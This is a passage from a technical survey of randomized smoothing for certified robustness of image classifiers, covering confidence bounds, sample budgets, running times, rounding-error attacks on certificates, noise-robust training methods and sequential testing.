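where z is 3.09 for α = 0.001. The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. At p = 0.99 or p = 0.01 it is about 0.01, a twenty-fifth of that.

The formula fails when the probability is very close to 0 or 1, because the rare outcome then occurs only a few times or not at all. In that case the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/n instead of 1/√n. If all n samples agree, the bound lies about ln(1/α)/n below 1, which is 6.9/n for α = 0.001. A margin of 0.005 therefore requires at least about 1,400 samples.

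A small error in p_A becomes a large error in the radius when p_A is near 1, because Φ⁻¹ is steep there. The table gives the approximate sample sizes needed for a fixed margin in the probability and for a fixed margin in the radius, using the Clopper–Pearson bound at α = 0.001.

| Observed share | Samples for a bound within 0.005 of the share | Samples for a radius within 0.05σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96,000 | 6,000 |
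| 0.9 | 36,000 | 11,000 |
| 0.99 | 5,300 | 53,000 |
| 0.999 | 1,800 | 330,000 |

The two columns show opposite trends. Estimating a probability accurately takes relatively few samples when it is near 0 or 1, but certifying close to an input's full radius takes many when that radius is large.

Incremental certification saves samples by bounding the probability that f and f′ disagree. After a light modification, this probability is close to 0, so a modest number of samples gives a tight upper bound. Estimating the top-class probability of f′ directly to the same precision would take many more samples whenever that probability is nearer to one half.

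The dependence on p also means that a fixed n suits few inputs. In Voráček's example, it is clear after 10 samples that a point cannot be certified, so the other 99,990 are wasted. For other points 100,000 samples are too few, but the user cannot simply draw more and recompute the bound, because the first test has already used up the error probability α. Adaptive sampling methods solve this by controlling the error over all possible stopping times.

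### What the confidence level covers

Before CERTIFY draws its samples, the chance that it will return a false certificate is at most α = 0.1%. A certificate it has already returned is either true or false, and α is not the probability that it is false.

The 0.1% is a share of the inputs processed, not of the certificates issued, so more than 0.1% of the certificates can be false. For example, if f returned each of two classes on exactly half of the noisy copies of every input in a test set, CERTIFY would abstain on nearly all of the inputs, and the few certificates it did issue would all be false.

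Some errors become likely when many inputs are certified. If each of the 500 ImageNet images in a typical evaluation had the full 0.1% chance of a false certificate, the chance of at least one would be 39%. For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the expected number would be 10. The real numbers are probably lower, because overestimating p_A makes a certificate false only if the smoothed classifier changes its prediction inside the slightly enlarged radius, and most networks are more robust than the formula can prove.

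Cohen and colleagues derived a correction for the whole test set. Let A be the share of m test inputs that CERTIFY classifies correctly with a radius of at least r. With probability at least 1 − q over the sampling, the true certified accuracy of g on this test set is at least

( A − α − √(2α(1 − α) ln(1/q)/m) − ln(1/q)/(3m) ) / (1 − α).

With m = 500 and q = 0.001, the correction lowers Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet result at radius 0.5 from 49% to 48.0%. It lowers a figure of 43% on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images to 42.8%. Cohen and colleagues left the correction out of their results because it is so small, and most later papers also report the uncorrected share. The correction covers only errors from the noise, not the much larger uncertainty about how well 500 images represent ImageNet.

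Hu and colleagues, who build deterministic certificates, object that even a 0.1% error rate is unacceptable in security-critical applications where guarantees must be absolute, and that a lower rate would require significantly more noisy copies. No number of samples brings α to zero, so the force of the first objection depends on the application's requirements. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because the number of samples needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Lowering α from one in a thousand to one in a million takes about twice as many samples for the same ceiling on the radius. If n stays at 100,000, the ceiling falls from 3.81σ to 3.64σ.

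For all 10,000 CIFAR-10 certificates to hold at once with 99.9% confidence, one can set α to one in ten million for each image. The ceiling is then 3.60σ. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, certified accuracy was not very sensitive to α.

### Running time

Running f takes nearly all the time, so the total time is proportional to n and to the size of the network. In the 2019 timings, an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer residual network and 110 seconds per ImageNet image with a ResNet-50, or about a thousandth of a second per noisy copy for ImageNet.

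Certification is still slow on newer hardware. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports times on A100 data-centre cards. Standard smoothing with 100,000 samples took 9.8 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with a 110-layer residual network, and 123.5 seconds per ImageNet image with a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The ImageNet time is longer than in 2019 because ViT-B/16 needs several times as much computation per image as a ResNet-50.

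Small devices are much slower because they cannot process many noisy copies at the same time. Lin and colleagues measured 92 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with the same type of residual network on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras. A Raspberry Pi 4 took 691 seconds, even with SqueezeNet, a network designed to be compact. Engineers quantize and prune models to run on devices like these.

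Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate from the 2019 timing that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images would take over 1,500 GPU-hours. At the 2026 timing, it would take about 1,700. Hu and colleagues note that the long running time has kept most evaluations to 1,000 images or fewer. Park and colleagues attribute the running time to CERTIFY starting from scratch on every input, and they train a surrogate network to predict the probabilities instead.

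### Rounding errors and false certificates

The proof of the certified radius treats pixel values and noise as real numbers. Computers store them as floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round the result of every addition. Some floating-point numbers can never result from adding noise to a given pixel value, so the last digits of a noisy pixel can reveal its original value.

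This undermines the proof's central idea that noisy copies of x and of x + δ fall in largely the same places, so f's behaviour on one set limits its behaviour on the other. Voráček and Hein calculated that, for a typical CIFAR-10 image, they could find a second image that differs by at most 2 in each number, on the 0 to 255 scale, and yet a noisy copy of the first has only about a 2 in 10 million chance of also being a possible noisy copy of the second. A base classifier that uses the last digits can classify the two sets completely differently.

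In the simplest example, the input is a single number. The base classifier subtracts 210/255 from the input, adds it back and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the input. It returns class 1 for essentially all noisy copies of 210/255, but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. At σ = 0.5, the standard procedure certifies a radius of 1.9 around 210/255 with the Clopper–Pearson bound, and 1.26 with a looser one. But the smoothed classifier predicts class 0 at 0, which is only 0.82 away and therefore inside both radii.

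Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images. They built a classifier that gets a certified radius of 3 on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, sorted into two classes, although every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a dishonest company could use this to fake certificates on a test set it knows in advance. They found no such problem in ordinary trained networks, where sound and unsound certificates were almost the same.

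Earlier the same year, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) presented an attack on ordinary networks in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*. They searched for perturbations just within the computed radius that exploit rounding to change the prediction. They found many against linear classifiers, whose exact radius is computed without sampling. In one case the computed radius was 333.6087764918925, and a perturbation shorter by one unit in the last digit changed the prediction.

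They also reported successful attacks on randomized smoothing, using a small network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. For each of 2,115 images, they found a promising direction by attacking f, scaled a perturbation in that direction to the certified radius, and tried 1,000 of its floating-point neighbours. At a noise level of 7, with pixel values from 0 to 1, the prediction changed for 21.1% of certified images with 100 noisy copies and for 4.8% with 10,000. At a noise level of 1, the rates were 0.24% and 0.05%.

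Voráček and Hein could not reproduce Jin and colleagues' smoothing result and suggest that it was due to chance in the sampling. Jin and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the majority vote changed, without testing whether the new majority was statistically significant. They also tried many candidate attacks per image. If each candidate had a 0.1% chance of changing the majority vote by accident, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 did so.

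The figures fit this explanation. When the number of noisy copies rose from 100 to 10,000, the success rate fell by more than three quarters at every noise level. Using more copies reduces sampling errors but not rounding errors. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how their success rate relates to the error probability α. Their results for linear classifiers are unaffected, but the smoothing result is not good evidence that rounding breaks the certificates of ordinary networks. The evidence that rounding can break certificates at all comes from the specially built classifiers.

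Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic as a remedy, in which the computer tracks an upper and a lower limit for every quantity, rounds both outwards and reports the lower limit of the radius. This reduced the success rate of their attack on random linear classifiers to zero. For smoothing, it would make the final calculation of the radius safe from rounding errors, but Voráček and Hein's false certificates arise earlier, when the computer adds noise to the image.

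Their repair avoids that addition. It rounds every noisy pixel to a whole number on the 0 to 255 scale, extended at both ends to make room for the noise, before passing the image to f. The theorem still applies because it holds for any base classifier, and the rounding counts as part of the base classifier. Since noisy pixels now take only whole-number values, the program can draw each one directly by comparing a random 64-bit integer with a table of precomputed, high-precision thresholds. Noisy copies of all images then lie on the same grid, so the last digits carry no trace of the original value. The method assumes only a source of fair random bits.

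Rounding after an ordinary floating-point addition would be less safe. Voráček and Hein estimate rounding errors of around 10⁻⁸ in single precision, small enough to disappear in most cases, but around 10⁻⁴ in half precision, where the problem would persist. This approach would also still rely on a standard Gaussian noise generator, which introduces its own rounding errors.

On 500 CIFAR-10 images, the repair changed certified accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points at any radius, compared with the standard procedure, for the main network tested. In the single-number example, it shrank the certified radius to 0.6, which no longer reaches the point with the other prediction.

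The time depends on whether the program draws new noise for each image. With new noise, a CIFAR-10 image took 31.7 seconds instead of 9.8. When Voráček and Hein used the same 100,000 noise patterns for every image, it took 9.9 seconds. Each certificate keeps its 0.1% error limit, but an unlucky set of patterns can affect many images. The test-set correction of Cohen and colleagues assumes independent errors, so it does not apply to results from shared noise.

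## How base classifiers are made accurate under noise

The proof of the certified radius holds for any base classifier f, but an ordinary network used as f yields almost no certificates. Gaussian noise moves an image much further than any perturbation the method certifies. At σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of a 224-by-224 colour image lies at an L2 distance of about 194 from the original, while typical certified radii are around 1. Cohen and colleagues explain that in so many dimensions almost no noisy copies fall near the original, so the distributions of noisy and natural images hardly overlap. A network trained only on clean photographs has not learned to classify such noisy inputs, so p_A falls sharply.

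Lin and colleagues measured how training on noisy images affects certified accuracy at σ = 0.5, using 100,000 noisy copies per test image. A smoothed residual network trained on clean CIFAR-10 images had a certified accuracy of 8.4% at radius zero, which is worse than guessing, and 0.8% at radius 0.5. The same type of network trained on noisy images reached 63.4% and 41.4%. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, noise training raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 0.2% to 45.4%.

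### Training on noisy images

The simplest remedy, which Cohen and colleagues adopted from Lecuyer and colleagues, is to add fresh Gaussian noise to every training image and keep its label. The training noise has the same σ as the certification noise. *Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) tested CIFAR-10 networks at many noise levels and found that each was competitive only at the level it was trained on. A deployer who wants to offer three noise levels therefore has to train three networks.

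Cohen and colleagues trained the classifiers behind their 2019 ImageNet results this way. Their summary table lists the 19% at radius 2.0 under σ = 0.50, but that must be an error, because radius 2.0 is above the ceiling for that noise level. Their full results list it under σ = 1.00.

### Adversarial training of the smoothed classifier

Random noise rarely points in the direction that harms a classifier most, so in 2019 Salman, Li and colleagues combined noise with adversarial training in SmoothAdv. For each training image, they search a small L2 ball for the perturbation that does most damage to the smoothed classifier g. Because g returns only a class, the search has no gradient to follow, so they attack the average of f's class scores over a few noisy copies instead. They then add noise to the perturbed image and train f on the result. This pushes decision boundaries away from the image,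 which raises p_A.

In results collected by Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, SmoothAdv raised ImageNet certified accuracy from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 27% at radius 2.0. The SmoothAdv classifier that reached 27% classified 40% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 44% for Cohen and colleagues' classifier. Extra training data raised SmoothAdv's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 from 57.6% to 63.4%.

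Other training methods aim to increase the certified radius without searching for attacks. MACER maximises it directly, and consistency training penalises f when its predictions differ between noisy copies of the same image. These methods soon reached similar certified accuracy. At radius 1.0 on ImageNet, SmoothAdv and MACER both reach 43% and consistency training 44%. Averaging an ensemble of networks gives 44.6%, but each extra network adds computation for every noisy copy.

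### Removing the noise first

All of these methods require special training of the classifier, which takes a lot of compute for a large model and is impossible for one that the deployer can only query. Denoised smoothing, which Salman, Sun and colleagues introduced in 2020, leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser in front of it, a second network that estimates the clean image from a noisy one. The guarantee holds without a new proof because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier f. But the early denoisers were too weak, and the method certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, well below the share certified with plain noise training.

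Carlini and colleagues replaced the custom denoiser with a diffusion model. These models generate images by removing noise in many small steps, so their training already consists of recovering images from Gaussian noise at every strength. At step t of its noise schedule, a diffusion model expects an image multiplied by √a, plus noise with variance 1 − a, where a is a known number that depends on t. Smoothing adds noise with variance σ² to an unscaled image. Multiplying that noisy image by √a gives what the model expects, provided that

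σ² = (1 − a)/a.

The procedure finds the step that satisfies this equation, rescales the noisy image, denoises it and classifies the result. Changing σ only requires choosing another step, so the same denoiser works at every noise level. Many diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so Carlini and colleagues halve the computed radius to convert it to the usual scale from 0 to 1.

They run the denoiser once per noisy copy instead of running all the remaining steps, which saves hundreds of network runs and is more accurate. They argue that the first run already has all the available information about the image, and that each further step adds a little new noise, which can only destroy some of that information. Many steps help when generating a picture from pure noise, but here the aim is to recover one particular picture.

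Carlini and colleagues used a publicly available diffusion model of 552 million parameters and a classifier that gets 88.6% of clean ImageNet images right. Without training anything themselves, they certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3.0 they certified 13.1%, compared with 20% for SmoothAdv.

*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to error in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The denoised image equals the original plus σ times that error, so stronger noise leaves the classifier with images further from its training data. Carlini and colleagues had earlier improved their CIFAR-10 results by fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images. Hedayatnia and colleagues fine-tune on harder cases. They draw random noise,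 change it in the direction that most increases the classifier's error after denoising, and train on the resulting image. On ImageNet at radius 3.0, this certified 29% of images, compared with 22% for fine-tuning on ordinary denoised images.

The other drawback is running time. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (Lei, Berner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the diffusion method took 3 minutes 52 seconds per ImageNet image with 10,000 noisy copies. A conventional noise-trained network took 1 minute 20 seconds with 100,000, so each noisy copy takes about 29 times as long with the diffusion denoiser.

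Lei and colleagues avoid this by training a single network that needs no separate denoiser. In pretraining, the network receives the same image with the same noise pattern at two neighbouring strengths. Training pulls the network's internal representations of the two versions together and pushes those of different images apart. This links heavily noisy images to clean ones, one noise level at a time. They then fine-tune a separate copy of the network on labelled images for each σ. Their largest model certified 51.2% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0 and 32.6% at 2.0. Certifying each image took 1 minute 41 seconds with 100,000 noisy copies.

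### Tuning a small part of a large model

A large pretrained model can also learn to handle noise directly, without retraining all of its weights. Fu and Wang (2024), in *Certified PEFTSmoothing*, freeze a vision transformer with 86.6 million parameters and train a small addition to it on noisy images. They tested three kinds of addition:

- LoRA adds a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, which together have far fewer entries than the original. This required 81,000 trained parameters.
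- Prompt-tuning inserts 100 trainable vectors into the input of every layer, for a total of 929,000 parameters.
- Adapters are small extra modules inside each layer, with 3.4 million parameters in all.

On CIFAR-10, LoRA and prompt-tuning did better than fine-tuning the whole model. Fu and Wang also tested a version for models that can only be queried. It trains a small network to add a helpful pattern to the image's pixels.

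Fu and Wang's headline result, over 98% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, is not comparable with the figures for other methods because the table behind it lists their results by noise level and everyone else's by radius. Their 98.2% at σ = 0.25 therefore appears beside Cohen and colleagues' 61% at radius 0.25. Their plots of accuracy against radius do allow a direct comparison, and they show the tuned models beating two conventional denoisers on CIFAR-10, while the diffusion denoiser stays slightly ahead of LoRA on ImageNet. The tuned model takes less compute to run than the diffusion denoiser because each noisy copy passes through only one network.

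In the same table, the LoRA model scores 61% on ImageNet at σ = 0.5 but only 3.9% on clean images. The 3.9% presumably comes from running f without noise. If so, tuning on noisy images has left the model unable to classify most clean ones, and a deployer who skipped the noise to save time would lose nearly all accuracy as well as the guarantee.

### Letting the noise level vary by input

A single σ for all inputs must favour either small or large radii, however good the base classifier is. Sun and colleagues show in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (December 2025) that the σ that gives the largest radius varies widely from image to image.

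Simply choosing the best σ for each input breaks the guarantee. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) points out that the proof requires the same noise distribution at x and at x + δ. If the system uses σ = 1.00 at x but the attacker's change makes it switch to σ = 0.25 at x + δ, the certificate doesn't cover its prediction at x + δ, because the certificate only describes the classifier with σ = 1.00.

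Sun and colleagues proved that σ may vary between inputs as long as it stays constant near the certified input x. If σ is constant within a distance R_σ of x, and the classifier with that σ has a certified radius R_c at x, the prediction is guaranteed not to change within the smaller of the two distances. This holds because the system behaves like an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed σ within that distance.

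To obtain R_σ, Sun and colleagues treat the choice of noise level as another classification problem and smooth that classifier too. An estimator network classifies noisy copies of the input as 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00. The usual procedure certifies the most common choice, and a second round of sampling with that σ certifies the class. Each round fails with probability at most α/2, so the total error probability is at most α. They train the estimator on images labeled with their best σ, which they determined using only 100 noisy copies per noise level. Some earlier methods stored a region of constant σ around each test input, so the result for one input depended on the inputs before it.

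Horváth and colleagues had used a similar construction in 2022 to choose between a smoothed classifier and an ordinary one. Inputs sent to the ordinary classifier get a more accurate prediction but no certificate. On ImageNet, the combination classified 80.0% of unaltered images correctly and certified 28.2% at radius 1.0. The smoothed classifier alone classified 57.2% correctly and certified 42.2% at the same radius.

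Dual smoothing also gives up some accuracy at individual radii to cover all of them. Sun and colleagues report relative gains of 8.6% to 17.1% over an earlier variable-noise method on ImageNet at radii from 0.5 to 1.5. At radius 1.0, for example, certified accuracy rose from 41.0% to 48.0%. In the same experiments, the diffusion method with a fixed σ = 0.50 reached 52.4% at that radius, and the better fixed noise level also beat dual smoothing at every other radius. But σ = 0.50 certifies nothing at radius 2.0, where dual smoothing reaches 17.0%, and σ = 1.00 classifies only 56.0% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 74.0% for dual smoothing. On CIFAR-10, certification took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1.

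### Certified accuracy in 2019 and now

The table gives certified accuracy in per cent for the main methods. The σ column lists the noise level used for each figure, in order of radius, or shows that the figure is the best of σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00.

| Method | σ | Samples per image | Outside models or data | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: noise training (2019) | 0.25, 0.50, 1.00 | 100,000 | none | 49 | 37 | 19 |
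| ImageNet: SmoothAdv (2019) | 0.25, 0.50, 1.00 | 100,000 | none | 56 | 43 | 27 |
| ImageNet: diffusion denoiser (2022) | 0.25, 0.50, 1.00 | 10,000 | diffusion model, classifier trained on extra data | 71.1 | 54.3 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet: single network without denoiser (2025) | best of three | 100,000 | none | 64.0 | 51.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet: diffusion denoiser, tuned on bad cases (2025) | 0.50, 0.50, 1.00 | 10,000 | diffusion model, pretrained classifier | 74 | 64 | 40 |
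| CIFAR-10: noise training (2019) | 0.50, 0.50 | 100,000 | none | 43 | 22 | – |
| CIFAR-10: SmoothAdv (2019) | best of three | 100,000 | extra training data | 63.4 | 39.6 | – |
| CIFAR-10: diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned (2022) | best of three | 100,000 | diffusion model, classifier pretrained on ImageNet-21k | 65.5 | 35.5 | – |
| CIFAR-10: diffusion denoiser, tuned on bad cases (2025) | 0.50, 0.50 | 10,000 | diffusion model | 62.8 | 46.6 | – |

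Certified accuracy on ImageNet has risen by 27 percentage points at radius 1.0 and roughly doubled at radius 2.0. The highest ImageNet figures, from Hedayatnia and colleagues, were measured on only 100 test images, so each has a standard error of four to five points. At radius 0.5 they lead Carlini and colleagues by 74% to 71.1%, which is well within that error. Their lead at radius 1.0 is more convincing, because the original diffusion method also scored 54% on those 100 images.

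The higher CIFAR-10 figures in Lin and colleagues' 2026 comparison don't belong in the table. They report that their own method certifies 81.1% of images at radius 0.5, using a network trained without noise. At σ = 0.5, that radius requires f to return the right class on at least 84% of the noisy copies. If f did so for 81.1% of the images, ordinary sampling would have certified nearly all of them, but it certified only 0.8% of the images. The method replaces the network with a linear approximation around the clean image, which is accurate only for small noise.

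The comparison also lists 78.4% for the asymmetric method of *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization*. That method adds different amounts of noise to different pixels, so it naturally certifies an ellipsoid instead of a ball, and its "radius" depends on how one measures the ellipsoid.

### Which parts a deployer replaces

Systems built from these parts usually change after certification. The classifier is the easiest part to replace, since a better one can go behind the same denoiser without further training. Replacing it can greatly change how many images are certified. Using the diffusion method with a classifier that gets 88.6% of clean images right, Carlini and colleagues certified 54.3% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0. When Lei and colleagues reran the method with a classifier that gets 81.35% right, they certified 41.4%. The test samples differed,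 but not by enough to explain the gap.

The denoiser depends less on the task than the classifier does, so there is less reason to replace it. But it is often the largest part of the system, so it is an obvious candidate for quantization or pruning. Every noisy copy passes through the denoiser, so changing it alters the images the classifier receives and therefore p_A.

Adapters and LoRA corrections take little compute to retrain and are likely to change often, for instance whenever new training data arrives. They can have a large effect despite their size. Fu and Wang's LoRA correction amounts to about 0.1% of the model's parameters, but the model isn't usable under noise without it. A certificate for a model with one adapter therefore may not hold with another, even though nearly all the weights are the same.

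Changing σ changes p_A even if the weights stay the same. Counts collected at σ = 0.25 don't give a valid estimate of p_A at σ = 0.50, so a new noise level requires new samples.

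## Using fewer samples to certify one fixed model

CERTIFY runs f on 100,000 noisy copies of every input to find the largest radius it can prove. Often the user only needs to know whether the prediction holds within a radius r chosen in advance, such as one set by a safety requirement. Voráček calls this by far the most common setting in the robustness literature. Checking a fixed radius usually takes far fewer samples than finding the largest one.

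The certified radius is at least r exactly when p_A is at least Φ(r/σ). At σ = 1, this threshold is 0.69 for r = 0.5, 0.89 for r = 1.25 and 0.98 for r = 2. The number of samples needed depends on how far p_A is from the threshold. If p_A were 0.69 or lower, f would return the top class on all 19 of 19 noisy copies less than 0.1% of the time, so 19 agreeing copies are enough to certify r = 0.5. Certifying r = 2 takes 301 agreeing copies. An input with a p_A of 0.70 is also above the threshold for r = 0.5, but certifying it takes about 27,500 samples, because the lower bound has to be within 0.0085 of the observed share.

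In an example by Voráček, the true probability is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4. After 1,000 samples, the chance that the observed share falls on the wrong side of the threshold is only about 2 in a billion.

### What a small fixed budget gives

A user may need fewer than 100,000 samples even to find the largest radius. Seferis, Kollias and Cheng (2024), in *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency*, ran Cohen and colleagues' classifiers with fewer samples at α = 0.001. The table shows some of the average certified radii.

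| Classifier | 100 samples | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | 0.203 | 0.319 | 0.385 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 1.00 | 0.284 | 0.448 | 0.513 |
| ImageNet, σ = 0.25 | 0.208 | 0.333 | 0.477 |
| ImageNet, σ = 1.00 | 0.425 | 0.663 | 0.875 |

Across all noise levels, cutting the budget from 10,000 to 1,000 samples reduced the average radius by 13% to 19% on CIFAR-10 and by 18% to 30% on ImageNet. Cutting it to 100 reduced the radius by about half. The paper's abstract says that using "one or two orders of magnitude" fewer samples typically reduces the radius by about 20%, but the paper's figures support this only for one order of magnitude.

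Seferis and colleagues also derived a rule for the loss. It multiplies the margin of the lower bound by the slope of Φ⁻¹. For p_A above about 0.8, the resulting loss is a nearly constant fraction of the true radius, so the share that remains is roughly

1 − 1.64 · z/√n.

With z at about 3.3 for α = 0.001, this gives 46% for 100 samples, 83% for 1,000 and 95% for 10,000. The rule overestimates the percentage when p_A is very close to 1. At p_A = 0.9999, the true radius is 3.72σ, but 1,000 samples can certify at most 2.46σ, or 66% of it. If a few hundred samples give a radius far below the required one, the rule can still help decide whether to continue by predicting whether more samples could reach it. A wrong prediction wastes samples or loses a certificate, but it cannot produce a false certificate.

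### Choosing a budget for each input

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, let the user specify how much radius to give up, for example 0.05, compared with a full budget of 100,000 samples. Their method works as follows:

1. Before certifying anything, compute a table that lists, for each possible p_A, the smallest sample size that keeps the expected loss within the limit. The table doesn't depend on the network or the data, and computing it takes less than a second.
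2. Run f on 1,000 noisy copies of the input and compute a lower and an upper bound on p_A.
3. Look up the sample sizes for both bounds and take the larger one.
4. Draw the remaining samples and compute the radius as usual.

The table assigns the most samples to inputs with p_A near 1, because their radius depends most on the sample size. It assigns none to inputs whose full-budget radius is below the permitted loss, since losing the entire radius is still within the limit.

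On 500 ImageNet images at σ = 1, the method reduced the running time from 962 to 250 minutes, using an average of about 26,000 samples per image. The average certified radius was 0.958, compared with 0.917 when every image got 26,000 samples. The largest loss in certified radius on any image was 0.05, compared with 0.35 when every image got the same number of samples.

The average certified radius overstates this method's benefit because it gives most weight to the easy inputs that receive the extra samples. At radius 1.0, the method certified 31.8% of images and the uniform budget 32.6%. The method's advantage appeared at radius 3.5, where it certified 13.4% and the uniform budget none, because 26,000 samples are too few to certify a radius that large. Chen and colleagues also offer a version that limits each input's loss to a percentage of its radius. This version works better for inputs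 with small radii but saves fewer samples. A limit of 1% still required about 67,000 samples per image.

The published algorithm uses 1,000 pilot samples to choose the sample size, then counts them again in the final bound. The Clopper–Pearson bound assumes a sample size that doesn't depend on the outcomes, so its guarantee no longer strictly applies. Using the pilot samples only for planning would fix this and require at most 1,000 extra samples per input.

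### Why repeated testing breaks the guarantee

Ordinary confidence bounds are not valid for deciding about a fixed radius if the program computes a new bound after every batch and stops as soon as one passes the threshold. Each bound has a 0.1% chance of being too high, so every extra test adds another chance of error. With ten tests on separate batches, the chance of at least one false success can reach about 1%.

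If the program adds each batch to the earlier ones, the tests overlap and the error grows more slowly, but it still grows. The law of the iterated logarithm, a classical result on random sums, implies that the observed share will at some point differ from the true probability by more than any fixed number of standard errors. If p_A is just below the threshold, a program that keeps testing will almost certainly issue a false certificate eventually. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) makes the general point that p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees when the data determine when to stop.

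### Sampling in stages

A program can test more than once if it divides α among the tests in advance. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, use four stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples:

1. Guess the top class from a separate set of 100 noisy copies, as in CERTIFY.
2. Draw fresh samples for the current stage and compute a lower bound on p_A with error probability α/4. If it reaches the threshold, certify the radius and stop.
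3. Otherwise compute an upper bound on p_A. If even this is below the threshold, stop without a certificate.
4. Otherwise go on to the next stage. Abstain if the last stage also fails to certify the radius.

If r equals σ, the threshold is 0.84. With Horváth and colleagues' settings, 96 or more top-class results out of the first 100 are enough to certify the input, and 70 or fewer end the attempt. Counts from 71 to 95 lead to the second stage.

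The four error probabilities add up to at most α, so the guarantee is as strong as CERTIFY's. Errors in the upper bound can only make the program give up on an input it could have certified, not issue a false certificate. The last stage has 120,000 samples because the stricter error limit requires about 20% more than CERTIFY's 100,000 to reach the same maximum radius.

Horváth and colleagues tested a noise-trained CIFAR-10 network at σ = 0.25. At r = 0.25, the first 100 samples were enough to certify or reject 75% of inputs, and only 3% reached the last stage. On average, the method used one twentieth as many samples as CERTIFY, and one thirty-fourth as many for a network with consistency training. At r = 0.75, or 3σ, it used about a sixth as many for the noise-trained network. The threshold is then 0.9987, and certifying an input takes more than 6,000 samples even if the network assigns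 them all the same class, so the first two stages can only reject inputs.

The same paper reduces the computation needed to certify ensembles. If the first five of ten networks agree on a noisy copy, the program skips the other five. Together with staged sampling, this made certifying a ten-network ensemble at r = 0.25 up to 67 times faster, which is faster than certifying one of its networks with CERTIFY.

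Staged sampling still wastes some data. Each stage discards the samples from earlier ones, and an input that narrowly fails with 1,000 samples is not tested again until another 10,000 are drawn. Voráček calls the method a heuristic, which can only refer to its efficiency, because its error guarantee is sound.

### An interval with exact coverage

Voráček improves on staged sampling with two tools, a tighter confidence interval and a way to test repeatedly as samples accumulate. The interval is the randomized Clopper–Pearson bound mentioned earlier. For k top-class results in n samples, draw a random number W between 0 and 1. The lower bound is the smallest p for which

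P(X > k) + W · P(X = k) > α,

where X is the number of top-class results in n samples if the true probability is p. With W = 1 this is the ordinary bound, and smaller values of W raise it towards the bound for k + 1 results.

The error probability is exactly α for every true p. Let a be the count at which the upper tail crosses α, so that P(X > a) is at most α but P(X ≥ a) is at least α. For any count above a, the bound always exceeds p and is therefore wrong. For any count below a, it is always right. At a itself it is wrong only when W is at most (α − P(X > a))/P(X = a). The total error probability is

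P(X > a) + P(X = a) · (α − P(X > a))/P(X = a) = α.

With two samples and α = 5%, the ordinary lower bound is 0.224 if both samples agree. If the true probability is 0.5, this bound never exceeds it, so its error probability is zero, although the user has allowed 5%. The randomized bound exceeds 0.5 when both samples agree and W is at most 0.2. These events have probabilities 0.25 and 0.2, so the error probability is exactly 5%.

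The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that no valid bound is more likely than this one to exclude a value that is too low. The drawback is that two people with the same counts can report different radii. W must also be drawn only once, since redrawing it until the radius looks good would be another form of repeated testing.

### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with probability at least 1 − α all of these intervals contain the true p_A. So the program can check the interval after every sample and stop as soon as it lies entirely above or below the threshold. The program keeps all its samples and doesn't need a fixed maximum number of samples.

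One construction uses the union bound, the rule that the chance of any error is at most the sum of the individual chances. Each test gets a share of α, and the shares must add up to at most α. A simple choice is to give the test at sample t a share of α/(t(t + 1)). Since 1/(t(t + 1)) equals 1/t − 1/(t + 1), neighbouring terms cancel and the shares add up to exactly α over infinitely many tests. But these shares shrink too fast to keep the intervals narrow. An interval's width is roughly proportional to √(ln(1/share)/t). At sample 131,072, the share is α divided by about 17 billion, which makes the interval about 2.1 times as wide as one planned for exactly that sample size.

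Voráček instead tests only when the number of samples is a power of two, and allots α/(k(k + 1)) to the test at sample 2ᵏ. These shares also add up to α. Sample 131,072 is 2¹⁷, so its share is α/306 and the interval is only about 1.35 times as wide as a planned one. Between two powers of two, the program keeps the last interval. That interval uses more than half of the current samples, so it is at most about √2 times as wide as one recomputed from all of them.

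The number of tests so far, k, is the base-2 logarithm of t. Up to a constant factor, the width is therefore

√( (ln(1/α) + ln ln t) / t ).

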